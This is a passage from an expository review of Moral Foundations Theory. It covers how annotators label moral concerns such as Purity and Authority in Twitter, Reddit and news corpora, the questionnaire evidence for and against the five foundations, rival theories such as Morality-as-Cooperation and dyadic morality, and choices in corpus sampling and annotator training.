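A father who says "I'm your dad! You need to respect me!" expresses the positive pole of the authority foundation. A vignette about an employee trying to undermine all of her boss's ideas in front of others illustrates the negative pole.

Authority can also be confused with Care, especially when the subject is punishment. Nguyen and colleagues quote an argument from an online debate that some children don't learn from spanking, so parents should take away something valuable instead. Annotators labelled it Authority, but Mformer classified it as Care. The annotators' label fits better because the writer assumes that parents should discipline their children, discusses only which method works, and never mentions that spanking hurts. A writer who opposed spanking because it frightens children would be making a Care argument.

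### Purity and Degradation

Our ancestors faced more infection when they left the trees, lived in larger and denser groups, and ate more meat, some of it scavenged. Graham and colleagues think that disgust evolved in response and later came to support moral reactions that have little to do with germs. Critics dispute how much of Purity disgust explains. The foundation's original triggers are waste products and people with diseases. For current triggers, Haidt and Joseph listed taboo ideas such as communism and racism in 2004, while Graham and colleagues list immigration and "deviant sexuality". The foundation's virtues are temperance, chastity, piety and cleanliness.

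Purity has the least settled definition of the five. In the Twitter manual, it concerns keeping sacred things pure, "such as the body or a relic", and protecting them from contamination. The Reddit manual covers both bodily and spiritual contamination, with grossness, impurity and sin as the vices. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a platform for testing the values of language models, uses a still wider definition that includes living in a more "natural" way and has self-discipline and self-improvement among its virtues. A post recommending organic food or a strict exercise routine could count as Purity under this definition, but that label would be hard to justify under the Twitter manual.

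Trager and colleagues give a tweet about restoring the "sanctity of free speech" as an example of Purity. The tweet belongs to the positive pole, while a Reddit comment that begins "Incest is disgusting" belongs to the negative pole.

Purity is easiest to separate from Care when an act is disgusting but hurts nobody. In one vignette, a morgue employee eats pepperoni pizza off a dead body. The corpse can't suffer and nobody else is present, so the scene is Degradation without Harm. If the dead man's widow walked in, it would involve Harm as well. Haidt called such stories "harmless yet offensive" when describing his study of the family that ate its dog. Haidt and Joseph trace the moral dumbfounding of American students to a culture that no longer supports a morality of purity.

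The word "disgusting" can mislead annotators. Trager and colleagues apply the Purity label to a tweet that calls it "absolutely disgusting" how retailers exploit a storm to sell their goods, because the writer expresses disgust. But the tweet complains that shops are profiting from people in trouble, and nothing sacred or clean is at stake, so Fairness or Care seems a better label. Such figurative uses may be common. In the Twitter corpus, annotators found Degradation in about 14 percent of the tweets about Hurricane Sandy and in only about 2 percent of those about All Lives Matter. A hurricane is not an obvious occasion for talk about sin, although some of the tweets may refer to the dirt it left behind.

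Religious language needs similar care. Hoover and colleagues note that a mention of prayer may indicate Purity, but someone who prays for another person's well-being may be expressing Care. They accept both labels but ask annotators to be conservative, to avoid inflating how often a concern appears.

Sometimes annotators can't tell from the text alone which foundation a post expresses. Hoover and colleagues imagine a post saying "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible." It would probably be about women's rights, and hence Fairness, if a secular liberal wrote it, but about abortion itself, and perhaps Purity, if a conservative Christian did. Annotators usually know nothing about the author.

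### Why a vice can be a virtue elsewhere

According to Moral Foundations Theory, people are prepared to care about certain things, but each culture decides what counts as good conduct. Graham and colleagues compare the foundations to five stone platforms that aliens built at a hundred identical sites around the world. People later put up different buildings at each site. Some built a temple on one platform and let the others decay, and some built a palace across all five. The platforms make some buildings easier to construct than others, but they don't determine what people build.

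Cultures differ in how much they build on each foundation. Graham and colleagues say that Buddhists prize the virtues of Care much more than classical Sparta or Nazi Germany did. The same virtue can also have different meanings in different cultures. According to Haidt and Joseph, temperance is a matter of reciprocity where food is scarce, since a greedy person leaves less for the group, and a matter of purity where people practise it to reach enlightenment.

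Authority is the hardest foundation to divide into a virtue and a vice, because cultures disagree about which pole is good. Graham and colleagues point out that American social conservatives see obedience and deference as virtues, while social liberals may see them as neutral or even as vices. Haidt and Joseph give an older example, the Arab ideal of *hamasa*, which the historian Reynold Nicholson described as a set of highly prized virtues, including bravery in battle, persistence in revenge, protection of the weak and "defiance of the strong". A poem could praise a man for defying a tyrant, which the ten labels place among the vices.

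An annotator has no good label for a poem that praises a hero for defying a ruler. Subversion describes the act but treats it as wrong, while the poet admires it. Care fits if the hero was protecting the weak, and Loyalty fits if he acted for his tribe, but neither covers the defiance itself. Liberty, which Haidt has suggested as a sixth foundation, would fit better. The manuals partly avoid the problem by referring to "legitimate" authority, since a rebel can deny that the ruler is legitimate, but the annotator then has to decide who the rightful ruler is or accept the writer's view.

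The Reddit manual gives "dissident" as an example of a vice word for Authority. A government newspaper might well use the word to condemn someone, but many newspapers abroad would use it as praise. Both would be writing about Authority, so the word keeps its foundation label across cultures but changes pole. Nguyen and colleagues cite such cultural differences as one reason for scoring foundations without poles.

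### Why the poles are not opposites

One number can't describe both Care and Harm, because a text with less Harm doesn't necessarily have more Care. A report of a beating need not mention kindness, and a recipe mentions neither kindness nor harm. Hoover and colleagues therefore have annotators mark each pole separately. They contrast "We must end suffering" with "We must provide kindness and compassion", which belong to the same foundation but are probably not psychologically equivalent, since the first asks people to stop something and the second asks them to do something.

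Fu and Rizoiu's counts support this, because their rates for the two poles add up to almost exactly the rate for the whole foundation. If a tweet counts towards the foundation whenever it has either pole, only about 1 percent of tweets had both (8.9 + 29.3 − 37.3 = 0.9). Most tweets had neither, and a single scale from Harm to Care would put them in the middle, together with the few that had both.

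It can also be unclear whether a negative label means that the writer condemns the conduct or supports it. Trager and colleagues explain a negative moral judgment as one that criticises or condemns immoral conduct, so a text labelled Harm would object to harm. But the sample spreadsheet in the Twitter manual contains one labelled text, a near-quotation from the Sex Pistols: "Cause I want to be anarchy, Its the only way to be". It is labelled Subversion, although the writer clearly favours anarchy. Someone who demanded prison for anarchists could get the same label.

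Trager and colleagues are not consistent about this either. They label as Care a tweet whose writer threatens to assault Hurricane Sandy if it hurts anyone the writer loves. They locate the vice in the threat of violence, although the writer is also objecting to harm. A count of negative labels therefore mixes people who condemn a violation with people who threaten or recommend one, and finding out which is more common requires reading some of the texts.

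### The ten labels

Some moral language fits none of the ten labels. "John is a good man" is a moral judgment that doesn't specify what is good about John. Trager and colleagues call this thin morality and give it its own label. The Twitter manual has only a non-moral label for texts outside the foundations, so none of its labels clearly fits a general moral judgment.

The table summarises the ten labels. The typical words come from the Twitter manual, where Hoover and colleagues offer them as reference points. A text can have a label without containing any of them.

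| Label | Concern in the text | Typical words |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Helping and protecting others | save, defend, protect, compassion |
| Harm | Hurting others, physically or emotionally | harm, war, kill, suffer |
| Fairness | Justice, equality, honest dealing | fair, equal, justice, honesty |
| Cheating | Injustice, dishonesty, exploitation | unfair, unequal, unjust, dishonest |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | solidarity, nation, family, support |
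| Betrayal | Deserting or turning on one's group | betray (in-group), abandon, rebel (against in-group) |
| Authority | Obedience, leadership, respect for tradition | duty, law, obligation, order |
| Subversion | Defying authority or neglecting one's role | rebel (against authority), chaos, disorder, betray (your role) |
| Purity | Keeping the body or sacred things clean | sacred, preserve, pure, serenity |
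| Degradation | Contaminating or debasing them | dirty, repulsive, disgusting, revolting |

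## Whether five categories are the right ones

Most of the evidence for the five categories comes from a questionnaire in which people describe their own values, so it is only indirect evidence about how to label what they write.

### The questionnaire behind the list

Jesse Graham, Haidt and others published the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) in 2011. It has 30 scored questions, six for each foundation. For half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone was cruel, is to their judgments of right and wrong. For the other half, they rate how much they agree or disagree with a statement, such as "I am proud of my country's history".

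If Loyalty is a single concern, people who score high on one Loyalty question should tend to score high on the other five. Factor analysis tests this. A researcher builds a model by proposing a few hidden quantities, called factors, and specifying which questions depend on which factor, then checks how closely the model reproduces the correlations in people's answers. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model does than one that treats all the questions as unrelated. A CFI of 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the error that remains, and should be no higher than about 0.06.

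The questionnaire's creators tested models with one to six factors on 34,476 people, mostly from Western countries. Zakharin and Bates (2021) report in *Remapping the foundations of morality* that a model with five correlated factors fit best. Its RMSEA of 0.046 was good, but its CFI was only 0.824, so the model still missed much of the pattern in people's answers. According to PsyPost, nearly nine in ten of the participants were white.

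The table shows how the five-factor model has done in some of the samples that Zakharin and Bates collected from published studies.

| Sample | People | RMSEA | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, online (2011) | 26,014 | 0.048 | 0.824 |
| Eastern Europe, online (2011) | 413 | 0.043 | 0.876 |
| New Zealand, national sample | 3,994 | 0.063 | 0.829 |
| Turkey, three samples | 1,432 | 0.104 | 0.850 |
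| Finland, national sample | 874 | 0.078 | 0.749 |
| South Korea, students | 478 | 0.068 | 0.681 |
| Sweden, students | 540 | 0.072 | 0.679 |
| Western countries, relevance questions only | 4,971 | 0.050 | 0.940 |
| Non-Western countries, relevance questions only | 1,997 | 0.060 | 0.940 |

The last two rows, from Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), suggest that some of the poor fit comes from mixing two question formats. Their paper, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory*, concluded that the structure holds across 30 societies. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers from 464,229 people and found that the model fits the full questionnaire much better once it allows for the two formats. The CFI may also understate the fit here, since it tends to be low when the questions correlate only weakly with one another.

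Zakharin and Bates eventually built a model with seven foundations that did fit. Care and Fairness stayed the same. Loyalty split into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, Purity split into purity and sanctity, and Authority narrowed to respect for hierarchy. The model also needed several broader factors, including one for a left-leaning or right-leaning pattern of answers. A model with that many parts is easier to fit, but this one also fitted four further samples with 9,225 people from the United States, Australia, China and elsewhere. Other researchers have found fewer than five factors. A British study found two, compassion and traditionalism.

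### Comparing one group with another

A Black American and a white American may be equally loyal to their groups, but the Black respondent may be less inclined to claim pride in the country's history and would then get a lower Loyalty score. Researchers who compare groups therefore need measurement invariance, meaning that the questionnaire works the same way in each group.

Invariance comes in degrees. Configural invariance means that the same questions belong to the same factors in every group. Metric invariance means that each question also reflects its factor equally strongly in every group, which lets researchers compare correlations. Scalar invariance, which researchers need to compare average scores, means that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average, whichever group they are in.

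Davis, Rice and colleagues (2016) gave the MFQ to two samples of Black and white American students, 1,183 people in all. In both samples, the MFQ showed metric but not scalar invariance across the two racial groups, so a difference in average scores between the groups could reflect the questions instead of the students' values. The link between conservatism and two of the binding foundations, Authority and Purity, was also weaker among the Black students.

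Support for the five factors is weaker in international comparisons. Zakharin and Bates describe a study of 8,055 people in 27 countries that used a 20-item version of the MFQ. It found five factors, but the questions in each differed substantially from those the theory assigns, and even a modified model fitted poorly. In *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, De Buck and Pauwels (2023) could not recover the five factors from 1,496 students' answers to a Dutch translation of the short version.

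In Iran, even configural invariance failed. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier comparison of Iranians and Americans. The Americans' answers about Care and Fairness formed one cluster and their answers about the binding foundations formed another, with no connection between the two. The Iranians' answers formed a single, densely connected network. The translators had also struggled with a question about acts being "unnatural". Atari and colleagues mention similar difficulties among young Muslim adults in Pakistan, where a factor analysis suggested that the MFQ could not reliably measure the five foundations.

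This problem also arises in text. "God willing" is a routine phrase in some countries and a mark of piety in others, so two newspapers with equal Purity scores may not be equally concerned with the sacred.

### Splitting Fairness in two

Atari and colleagues, who include several of the MFQ's creators, responded with a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, and a change to the theory. Some critics had complained that the foundations ignored inequality, and others had argued that rewarding people according to merit was a separate concern. The MFQ-2 therefore replaces Fairness with two foundations, Equality and Proportionality, and a person can care about both. Giving everyone on a team the same bonus satisfies Equality, while giving the hardest worker the most satisfies Proportionality.

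The team wrote 116 statements and dropped the relevance format. They then cut the list in stages, testing it on 840 people in the United States and India, 971 in those two countries and Iran, and 1,549 in the United States, Ecuador and China. Finally, they gave 50 statements to 3,902 people in 19 other countries and kept 36, six for each foundation.

The final questionnaire reached a CFI of 0.979 and an RMSEA of 0.024 in a model that lets any statement depend on any factor. These figures somewhat overstate the fit, because the team had just used the same data to discard 14 statements that blurred the distinctions between factors. A confirmatory model fitted across all 19 countries had a respectable RMSEA of 0.052, but its CFI of 0.896 was still short of 0.95. This fit is better than the old questionnaire's in most single countries, even though the new samples were far more varied.

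How much people cared about Equality was only weakly related to how much they cared about Proportionality, or reward according to merit. The average correlation within countries was 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

Atari and colleagues also checked invariance, using a method that allows up to 25 percent of the model's parameters to vary between countries. For the average levels of the answers, the share that varied was 5.3 percent for Care, 11.4 for Proportionality, 16.7 for Authority, 21.9 for Equality, 24.6 for Loyalty and 39.5 for Purity. Researchers can therefore compare countries on every foundation except Purity, although Loyalty is only just within the limit.

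The split may not carry over to text. All six Equality statements in the MFQ-2 are about money, resources or rewards, such as whether the world would be better if everyone earned the same, and none is about discrimination. Trager and colleagues adopted Equality as a label for their Reddit corpus, but their manual counts discrimination and prejudice among its vices. The questionnaire results show that wanting equal incomes differs from wanting effort to be rewarded, but not that a post against racist policing expresses the same concern as a post against high salaries. Many people would endorse one and reject the other.

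### Liberty, honour and ownership

Some good evidence supports Liberty, the sixth foundation Haidt suggested. In *Understanding Libertarian Morality*, Iyer, Koleva and colleagues (2012) studied 11,994 self-identified libertarians in an online sample. The libertarians put individual liberty first and endorsed every other moral principle less than liberals and conservatives did. If they were scored on only the five foundations, they would appear to have hardly any moral concerns.

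The British researchers who found two factors in the MFQ also added nine questions about Liberty. Their data supported three factors (compassion, traditionalism and liberty) rather than six. In that sample, Liberty was easier to distinguish from the other foundations than those foundations were from one another.

Honour is a candidate foundation because of research in Iran. Atari and Graham interviewed Iranians about morality and found concerns similar to the original foundations, along with a prominent one called *qeirat*, which has no exact English equivalent. It covers guarding and defending female relatives, romantic partners, the wider family and the nation. A 24-item scale for it correlates strongly with Loyalty, Authority and Purity, which counts against a separate foundation if a new foundation must be distinct from the existing ones. However, a story about a brother who avenges an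 insult to his sister is recognisably about one concern, and an annotator using the five foundations would have to record it as two or three.

Ownership has also been suggested as a possible foundation, with theft as its vice. It is missing from the original list even though almost every society has rules against stealing. The MFQ mentions property only once, in a Fairness question about inheritance. An annotator who reads "someone stole my bike" will probably choose Cheating. That label fits badly because a thief has usually made no bargain with the victim.

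### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019) argue in *Mapping morality with a compass* that Moral Foundations Theory omits property rules because it has no underlying theory of cooperation from which to derive its foundations. Their alternative, Morality-as-Cooperation, starts with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do.

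According to Curry and colleagues, morality is the collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. These problems arise in nonzero-sum games, where both players can gain by cooperating, and both natural selection and culture favour ways of doing so. Game theory distinguishes several such problems, each with its own solution, and each solution should give rise to its own moral domain. Curry and colleagues identify seven of these domains.

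| Domain | Problem it solves | Virtues | Vices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Helping genetic relatives | Duty of care to kin | Neglect, incest |
| Group | Coordinating with others | Loyalty, unity, conformity | Betrayal, treason |
| Reciprocity | Stopping free riders | Trustworthiness, forgiveness | Cheating, ingratitude |
| Heroism | Settling a contest by displaying strength | Bravery, generosity | Cowardice, miserliness |
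| Deference | Settling a contest by giving way | Respect, obedience, humility | Disrespect, hubris |
| Fairness | Dividing something both sides want | Impartiality, equality | Favouritism |
| Property | Avoiding fights over possessions | Respect for property | Theft, trespass |

Heroism and Deference are the least obvious pair. When two animals want the same food, a fight may injure both. If each shows its strength instead and the weaker one gives way, neither gets hurt. Curry and colleagues argue that this is why people admire both bravery and humility, which otherwise look contradictory. Property similarly prevents fights if everyone defers to whoever had a thing first.

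Three of the seven domains correspond roughly to Loyalty, Authority and Fairness. Family, Heroism and Property have no foundation of their own, and Reciprocity falls under Fairness in Moral Foundations Theory. Care and Purity are not among the seven because neither corresponds to a particular type of cooperation, and Curry and colleagues predict that neither will form a coherent domain. A parent who feeds a child and a stranger who helps an injured cyclist would both get a Care label, but in Curry and colleagues' theory kinship explains only the parent's behaviour.

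Curry and colleagues built a questionnaire with questions for each domain and compared it with the MFQ in four studies. Their results supported the seven-factor model but not the MFQ's five-factor model. In a British sample of 1,042 people, the five-factor model had a CFI of 0.910 even after they allowed for the MFQ's two question formats. They rejected the model on this basis, though the stricter test of the MFQ-2 produced a slightly lower CFI.

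Other teams' results for the prediction about Care and Purity are mixed. Zakharin and Bates found that Care held together and Purity did not. Care was also among the most coherent of the six foundations in the MFQ-2, but this is weaker evidence because nearly all the Care statements are variations on compassion for people who suffer. An everyday objection is that people condemn cruelty to animals, such as a zoo trainer jabbing a dolphin, even though the trainer has betrayed no relative, partner or group.

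Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse, who support the theory, also tested it by searching anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for the seven kinds of cooperation. Where the accounts recorded a moral judgement of this behaviour, it was favourable, and most of the seven appeared in most societies. This is good evidence that the seven are widespread, but it can't show that the list is complete, because the researchers looked only for behaviour on it.

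### One template for all moral judgment

Kurt Gray and his collaborators think the search for separate domains is a mistake. In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) propose that people judge every act against a single template of two minds, an agent who intends something and a victim who suffers. They call the theory dyadic morality because the template involves a pair. An article in *The Psychologist* reduces it to the questions of how much the victim suffers and how much the perpetrator intends the harm. A baby who bites a chief executive provokes little outrage because the baby can barely intend anything and the executive can look after himself.

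Many people condemn a family for eating its dead dog, even when the story is written so that no one is harmed, which is an obvious difficulty for a theory that bases moral judgment on harm. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018), Schein and Gray deal with such cases by redefining harm as something people perceive, quickly and to varying degrees, whether or not an experimenter agrees that it is there. They predict that people condemn an act more strongly when it breaks a norm, makes them feel worse, and seems more harmful to them.

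Harm and wrongness then influence each other. In dyadic comparison, an act seems more wrong the more closely it resembles an agent hurting a victim. In dyadic completion, an act that already seems wrong leads people to see a victim. The people in Bhubaneswar who thought a widow's fish dinner offended her dead husband's spirit would be a good example of completion.

Haidt's model also allows for imagined victims, but it treats them as excuses that people think of after judging. If so, people should find more victims when they have time to think. In 2014, Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward asked people whether supposedly harmless offences had victims, and made some of them answer quickly. Those under time pressure saw more victims. This is probably the best single result for dyadic morality, since it suggests that perceiving harm is part of the intuition. It does not show that the perception comes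 before the condemnation, or that people respond only to harm.

Gray and Jonathan Keeney attacked the evidence for separate foundations more directly in 2015. Experimenters had typically represented harm with acts such as murder and abuse, and impurity with acts such as sex with a dead chicken. Gray and Keeney found that the impurity stories were stranger and less serious than the harm stories, so the strangeness could explain why people judge the two sets differently. Such studies use the pluralists' own materials and definitions, so Gray's side wrote that they had "disconfirmed moral foundations theory on its own terms" in *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

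Pluralists don't accept this. Pizarro and Tannenbaum, in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, a commentary published alongside the 2012 article, praised the theory's simplicity but doubted that it could account for several findings about moral judgment. Defining harm as perceived harm also makes the theory harder to refute. If an insult to God counts as harm whenever a believer sees it that way, few condemned acts will lack a victim. Schein and Gray can reply that researchers can measure perceived harm by asking people how much they see. But saying that flag-burning harms the nation is still a different reason from saying that a punch harms a child, and researchers who study moral language usually want to know which reason a writer gave.

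The better replies come from experiments in which people judge impurity and harm differently. Joshua Rottman and Liane Young (a co-author of the 2012 article on dyadic morality) proposed that the amount matters less for impurity than for harm. Stealing a hundred dollars is much worse than stealing one, but a trace of something defiling may be almost as bad as a lot of it. A team with 23 African collaborators repeated their test with 783 people at 12 sites in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Tanzania, and got results consistent with the original American ones.

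Harm and purity may also differ in how much intent matters. People readily excuse accidental harm, but some studies found them less forgiving of accidental incest or of unknowingly eating a forbidden food. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) distinguishes two ways Gray and Keeney's criticism could apply. The difference might come entirely from badly matched stories, or it might be real but smaller once researchers match the stories for strangeness, severity and whether the act affects oneself or others. The paper tests these possibilities with a preregistered replication of a study that had found no difference, and a meta-analysis of both studies' results.

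The argument has moved from whether harm explains everything to how large the remaining differences are under fair comparisons. Even a solid difference would show that people judge some impure acts by somewhat different rules, but not that there are five foundations.

### Is Purity one thing?

Both rival theories reject Purity, and it has the weakest support in the pluralists' own data. In the MFQ-2, the Purity factor depends mostly on statements about sex. A statement's loading measures how strongly it reflects a factor, and values below about 0.30 are usually too weak to count. The statements praising chastity and virginity have loadings of 0.84 and 0.79. The statement about preferring natural medicines has a loading of 0.25, and the one comparing the body to a temple has a loading of only 0.21, less than its loading on Authority. Atari and colleagues also found that the temple statement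 varied most between countries.

Gray and three colleagues reviewed the concept of purity in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (2022) and counted about nine meanings, from obeying God to not eating revolting things. They argue that researchers have used the word for any moral wrong without an obvious victim. A category defined by the absence of a victim is unlikely to have a single emotion of its own, so they also reject the special link between purity and disgust. They see purity as a loose set of themes in how people talk about morality.

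Defenders of the Purity category can point to what its scores predict. On the original MFQ, people with higher scores are more easily disgusted, attend religious services more often, value self-discipline more and disapprove more of casual sex. Researchers have also linked the scores to vaccine hesitancy. The theory's website lists studies in which Purity and harm behave differently, and defenders can also cite the experiments on traces and intent.

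These findings justify measuring Purity, but they don't show that it is a single construct. A score that combines piety, prudishness and squeamishness would predict church attendance, sexual attitudes and disgust even if the three traits had separate causes. The critics have the better case on this point. For labelling text, however, a loose set of moral themes may be enough, provided that readers can recognise the themes and the researcher reports which ones appeared.

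### What each theory predicts about labelled text

Factor analysis shows which values the same people tend to hold, not which concerns appear together in a text. If people who care about tradition also tend to care about patriotism, their answers about the two would form one factor, but a reader could still tell a post about respecting one's grandparents from a post about the national team. The poor fit of the five-factor model is therefore a weaker objection to labeling texts with five categories than to giving people five personality scores.

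The theories make predictions about text, though none was designed for it. If the foundations are separate concerns, many texts should express Loyalty or Purity without Care. Dyadic morality suggests that Harm should accompany most other negative labels, and that people who condemn supposedly victimless acts should often name a victim, such as the children of parents who watch pornography. Morality-as-Cooperation implies that texts labeled Care or Purity will contain a mix of different moral concerns, and that posts about theft or cowardice will get labels that don't fit.

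The counts for each label limit how often labels can overlap. In the Twitter corpus, the five base rates add up to 163 percent, or an average of 1.63 foundations per tweet. Since no tweet can have more than five, at least 16 percent of tweets must have two or more, and the true figure could be much higher. Some of this overlap is disagreement between annotators, because a tweet can get two labels when one annotator sees Care and another sees Fairness.

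Trager and colleagues provide an indirect figure for how often foundations occur together on Reddit. They selected about 20,000 comments, partly by how closely the wording matched word lists for each moral concern, and 16,123 remained after they removed duplicates. They attribute the duplicates, almost a fifth of the selection, to comments in which several foundations, or both poles of one, occur together. This suggests that the vocabularies overlap, but human readers had not yet labelled the comments.

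The Reddit figures also rule out the most literal version of the dyadic prediction. In Chen and colleagues' counts, 29.5 percent of the comments have a Fairness label and 26.5 percent have a Care label. Even if every Care comment also had a Fairness label, at least 3 percent of all comments, or about a tenth of the Fairness comments, would have Fairness without Care. Harm is the most common of the ten labels in the hate-speech corpus that Fu and Rizoiu counted, which is consistent with dyadic morality, but hate speech would contain a lot of harm under any theory.

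A proper test needs the number of texts that carry each pair of labels. Because 40.6 percent of the tweets in the Twitter corpus have a Care label, about two in five Purity tweets would have one by chance, and only a clearly higher share would support Gray. The result also depends on whether researchers include non-moral texts. Including them makes the moral labels seem to go together, because these texts lack all of them. Leaving these texts out makes the labels seem to exclude one another, because every remaining text without one label must have another.

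Even a complete count would not settle the matter, because the Twitter annotators learned to label mainly what a text makes explicit, and dyadic morality is about what people perceive. A post that says only "incest is disgusting" gets a Degradation label and no Harm label, but its author may be thinking of a child harmed by it. To test the theory on text, researchers would have to ask readers separately who, if anyone, the writer thinks is being hurt.

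### Choosing a list

The original five categories have a large practical advantage because people have already labelled tens of thousands of texts with them. A researcher who uses them can train a tool, check it against human labels and compare the results with earlier work. Other lists may describe morality better, but the improvement would have to be large enough to justify giving up this advantage.

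Splitting Fairness into Equality and Proportionality is worthwhile when the texts are about wages, taxes, welfare or university admissions, where both sides appeal to fairness but mean different things by it. The Reddit corpus already has both labels, and researchers can merge them later, but splitting a single Fairness label would require rereading the texts. However, Trager and colleagues report low base rates for Proportionality, as well as for Loyalty and Purity, so a tool has few examples to learn from. A researcher who adopts the split should also decide in advance which of the two labels covers discrimination.

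The seven cooperative domains suit material in which family duty, courage or property matters, such as folk tales, war reporting or disputes between neighbours. The reasons for including each domain are clearer than those for the foundations, and researchers have begun to train a classifier on the domains. They are a poor choice for studying compassion towards strangers or animals, because it has no domain of its own.

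Dyadic morality is more useful for adding two questions to the five categories than for replacing them: who does the writer blame, and who does the writer think is suffering? It does not offer a competing set of topics, and a single Harm label would reveal little about a debate in which everyone claims that someone is being hurt. Both sides of an argument about abortion might get that label, but the answers to the two questions would show that they have different victims in mind.

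Researchers can add a missing concern to the five foundations without replacing the whole list. Someone studying protests against lockdowns can add Liberty, and someone studying Iranian posts can add honour, as long as annotators label a sample to show that they can recognise the new category. Purity, however, needs to be divided. With little extra work, researchers can mark whether each Purity text concerns sex, religion, or food and the body, or merely uses a word like "disgusting", so that a rise in complaints about dirty streets isn't mistaken for a religious revival.

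## Labelling texts by hand

To label texts by hand, researchers choose the unit of text, write a manual, train annotators, select the texts, have several people label each text independently, and merge their answers. Mistakes in these labels carry over into every method that researchers train or test on them.

Three large English-language corpora appear often in the literature, and their creators made different choices at almost every step. Hoover and colleagues built the Twitter corpus, and Trager and colleagues built the Reddit corpus. The news corpus comes from the project behind the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD). *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) compares it with the other two.

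| | Twitter | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 35,108 tweets on seven topics | 16,123 comments from 12 forums | Passages in US news articles |
| Annotators | 13 trained students | 5 trained students, chosen from 27 | 557 crowd workers who finished the task |
| Labels | Ten poles, non-moral | Six foundations, thin morality, non-moral | Five foundations, without poles |
| Task | Mark every label that fits | Mark every label that fits and rate one's confidence | Highlight passages that express one assigned foundation |

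The Twitter topics are Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, the 2016 US presidential election, hate speech, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo.

The table follows the original papers where they give a count, because later papers give different numbers. Ren and colleagues computed agreement across 23 Twitter annotators. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) also reports 23 annotators for 33,686 tweets, and six for 17,885 Reddit comments. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) reports 33,858 tweets and 17,886 comments. Two studies that used "the Twitter corpus" may therefore have used slightly different tweets, so anyone comparing their F1 scores should check the counts first.

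### The unit and the manual

Tweets are convenient to label because they are short and usually complete. Reddit comments are harder to label. In the forum r/AmItheAsshole, commenters judge a story told in a separate post, and Trager and colleagues' annotators labelled the comments without reading that post, largely because posts are long. Annotators who needed the missing context were supposed to report low confidence.

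Hashtags can supply some context. In the Reddit manual, "We have endured too much!" might count as Loyalty, and adding #BLM might make it Care or Equality as well. But a hashtag alone doesn't make a post moral. For example, a post about having fries with a drink is still non-moral if it ends in #Equality.

News articles are too long for one set of labels to be informative, so the crowd workers chose which passages to highlight and label. Their highlights show where the moral language is, but the labels are harder to compare, since one worker may highlight a clause and another the whole paragraph.

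The manual must also specify how far annotators may go beyond the literal words. Hoover and colleagues give the example of someone who says they are going to "MURDER THAT DOG" because it is too cute, which a sensible reader would not label Harm. They let annotators infer what the author meant only when the inference is easy to defend. Trager and colleagues allow more inference, but have annotators record whether the moral content is explicit or implicit and rate their confidence on a three-step scale.

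Hoover and colleagues sometimes also asked annotators to pick the main foundation in a text. Annotators agreed well enough on which foundations were present but much less on which was the main one, so the team recommends marking only whether each foundation is present.

### How much training annotators need

The students who labelled the Reddit texts trained for two months, with lectures, readings, discussions and practice texts. In both student projects, annotators discussed their early disagreements and sometimes changed a label. Hoover and colleagues think such training should stop at some point, because more of it amounts to "fabricating agreement". There are no established correct labels for moral content, and if trained readers keep disagreeing about a text, its link to the foundation may be weak.

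Trager and colleagues kept the five best of their 27 trainees, judging them partly by how well they agreed with the others. This is a reasonable way to remove careless people, but it also removes careful ones who read texts unusually, and it raises the agreement the team can report.

By contrast, the crowd workers who labelled the news corpus received only a brief online training and were asked for quick reactions, on the grounds that moral judgments are intuitions. In six earlier studies by members of the corpus team, extensive training had not made moral labels more reliable or valid. This approach fits the theory better, but it probably leads workers to apply labels generously, because each worker looked for one randomly assigned foundation per article, and a person told to look for Purity is likely to find more of it than a person asked an open question.

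### Oversampling moral texts

Most writing isn't about right and wrong. If 1 percent of comments express Purity, researchers who want 500 examples need annotators to read about 50,000 comments, preferably three times each. Both student projects found purely random sampling impractical, even within topics and forums they had picked for their moral content.

The Hoover and Trager teams both selected texts using embedding similarity, an automatic estimate of how close a text's wording is to a list of moral words. For each Twitter topic, Hoover and colleagues took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for each of the ten poles and added 500 that scored near zero, so only about one tweet in eleven was chosen for a low score. Trager and colleagues took half their comments from those scoring in the top 5 percent for a moral concern and half from the rest.

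The effect on base rates can be large. Suppose that 60 percent of the comments in the top 5 percent are moral, and 20 percent of the rest are. The true base rate is then 22 percent (0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 20), but a sample drawn half from each group has a base rate of 40 percent. Researchers can correct for this if they know which group each comment came from. Otherwise they can't use the corpus to estimate how common moral language is on the platform, and a tool's precision will usually be lower on ordinary posts than on the corpus.

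Oversampling doesn't guarantee many examples either. Only 323 of the 16,123 Reddit comments were labelled Purity by at least half the annotators. On Twitter, the amount of moral content varies widely by topic. By the same rule, 90 percent of the hate-speech tweets are non-moral, compared with 30 percent of the Black Lives Matter tweets.

Choosing texts by their wording also favours explicit moral language. The Reddit manual quotes a fan who will support the team whether it wins or loses, "10-0 or 0-10". The post expresses Loyalty without any typical Loyalty word, so posts like it are less likely to enter a corpus. The news corpus has the same bias because it excludes articles with no word from an earlier moral dictionary. Tests on these corpora therefore probably overstate the performance of tools that depend on vocabulary.

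### Measuring agreement

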